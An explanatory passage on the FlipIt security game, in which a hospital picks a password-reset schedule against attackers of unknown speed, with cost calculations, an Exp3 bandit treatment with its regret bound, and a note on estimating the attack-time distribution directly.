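Sometimes a defender knows everything about the game except how quickly attackers succeed, and can learn this from a check at the end of each period. In a simple version of the game FlipIt, a hospital resets the password of a shared account from time to time, at a cost of 4. Some days after each reset, an attacker secretly obtains the new password, and the hospital then loses 1 per day until the next reset. The hospital can calculate its loss for the period only because a forensic check at each reset reveals when the attacker got in.

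Suppose attackers need 10 days half of the time and 30 days otherwise. The average cost per day is then

- 4/10 = 0.40 with a reset every 10 days,
- (4 + 0.5 × 5)/15 = 0.43 with a reset every 15 days,
- (4 + 0.5 × 20)/30 = 0.47 with a reset every 30 days.

If attackers always needed 30 days, a reset every 30 days would be best, at 0.13 per day. A hospital that resets every 10 days never finds an intruder in either case, so it can't tell which schedule is better. It also has to try longer periods. A 30-day period is more informative because when the attacker got in also shows how a shorter period would have performed.

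The hospital can treat this as a bandit problem. A 30-day block can be divided into three 10-day periods, two 15-day periods or one 30-day period. The hospital uses Exp3 to choose one of these schedules for each block, then updates Exp3 with the block's loss. As long as the attackers' speed doesn't depend on the hospital's earlier choices, expected regret against the best of the three schedules grows only as √T. But the bound on regret takes about 4,500 blocks, or 370 years, to fall to 0.1 per day.

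The hospital can learn much faster if the time attackers need always comes from the same distribution, because it can then estimate that distribution directly. After 100 periods of 30 days, or about eight years, the standard error would be 5 percentage points for its estimate of the share of attackers who need only 10 days, and about 0.03 for its estimate of the daily cost of 30-day periods.
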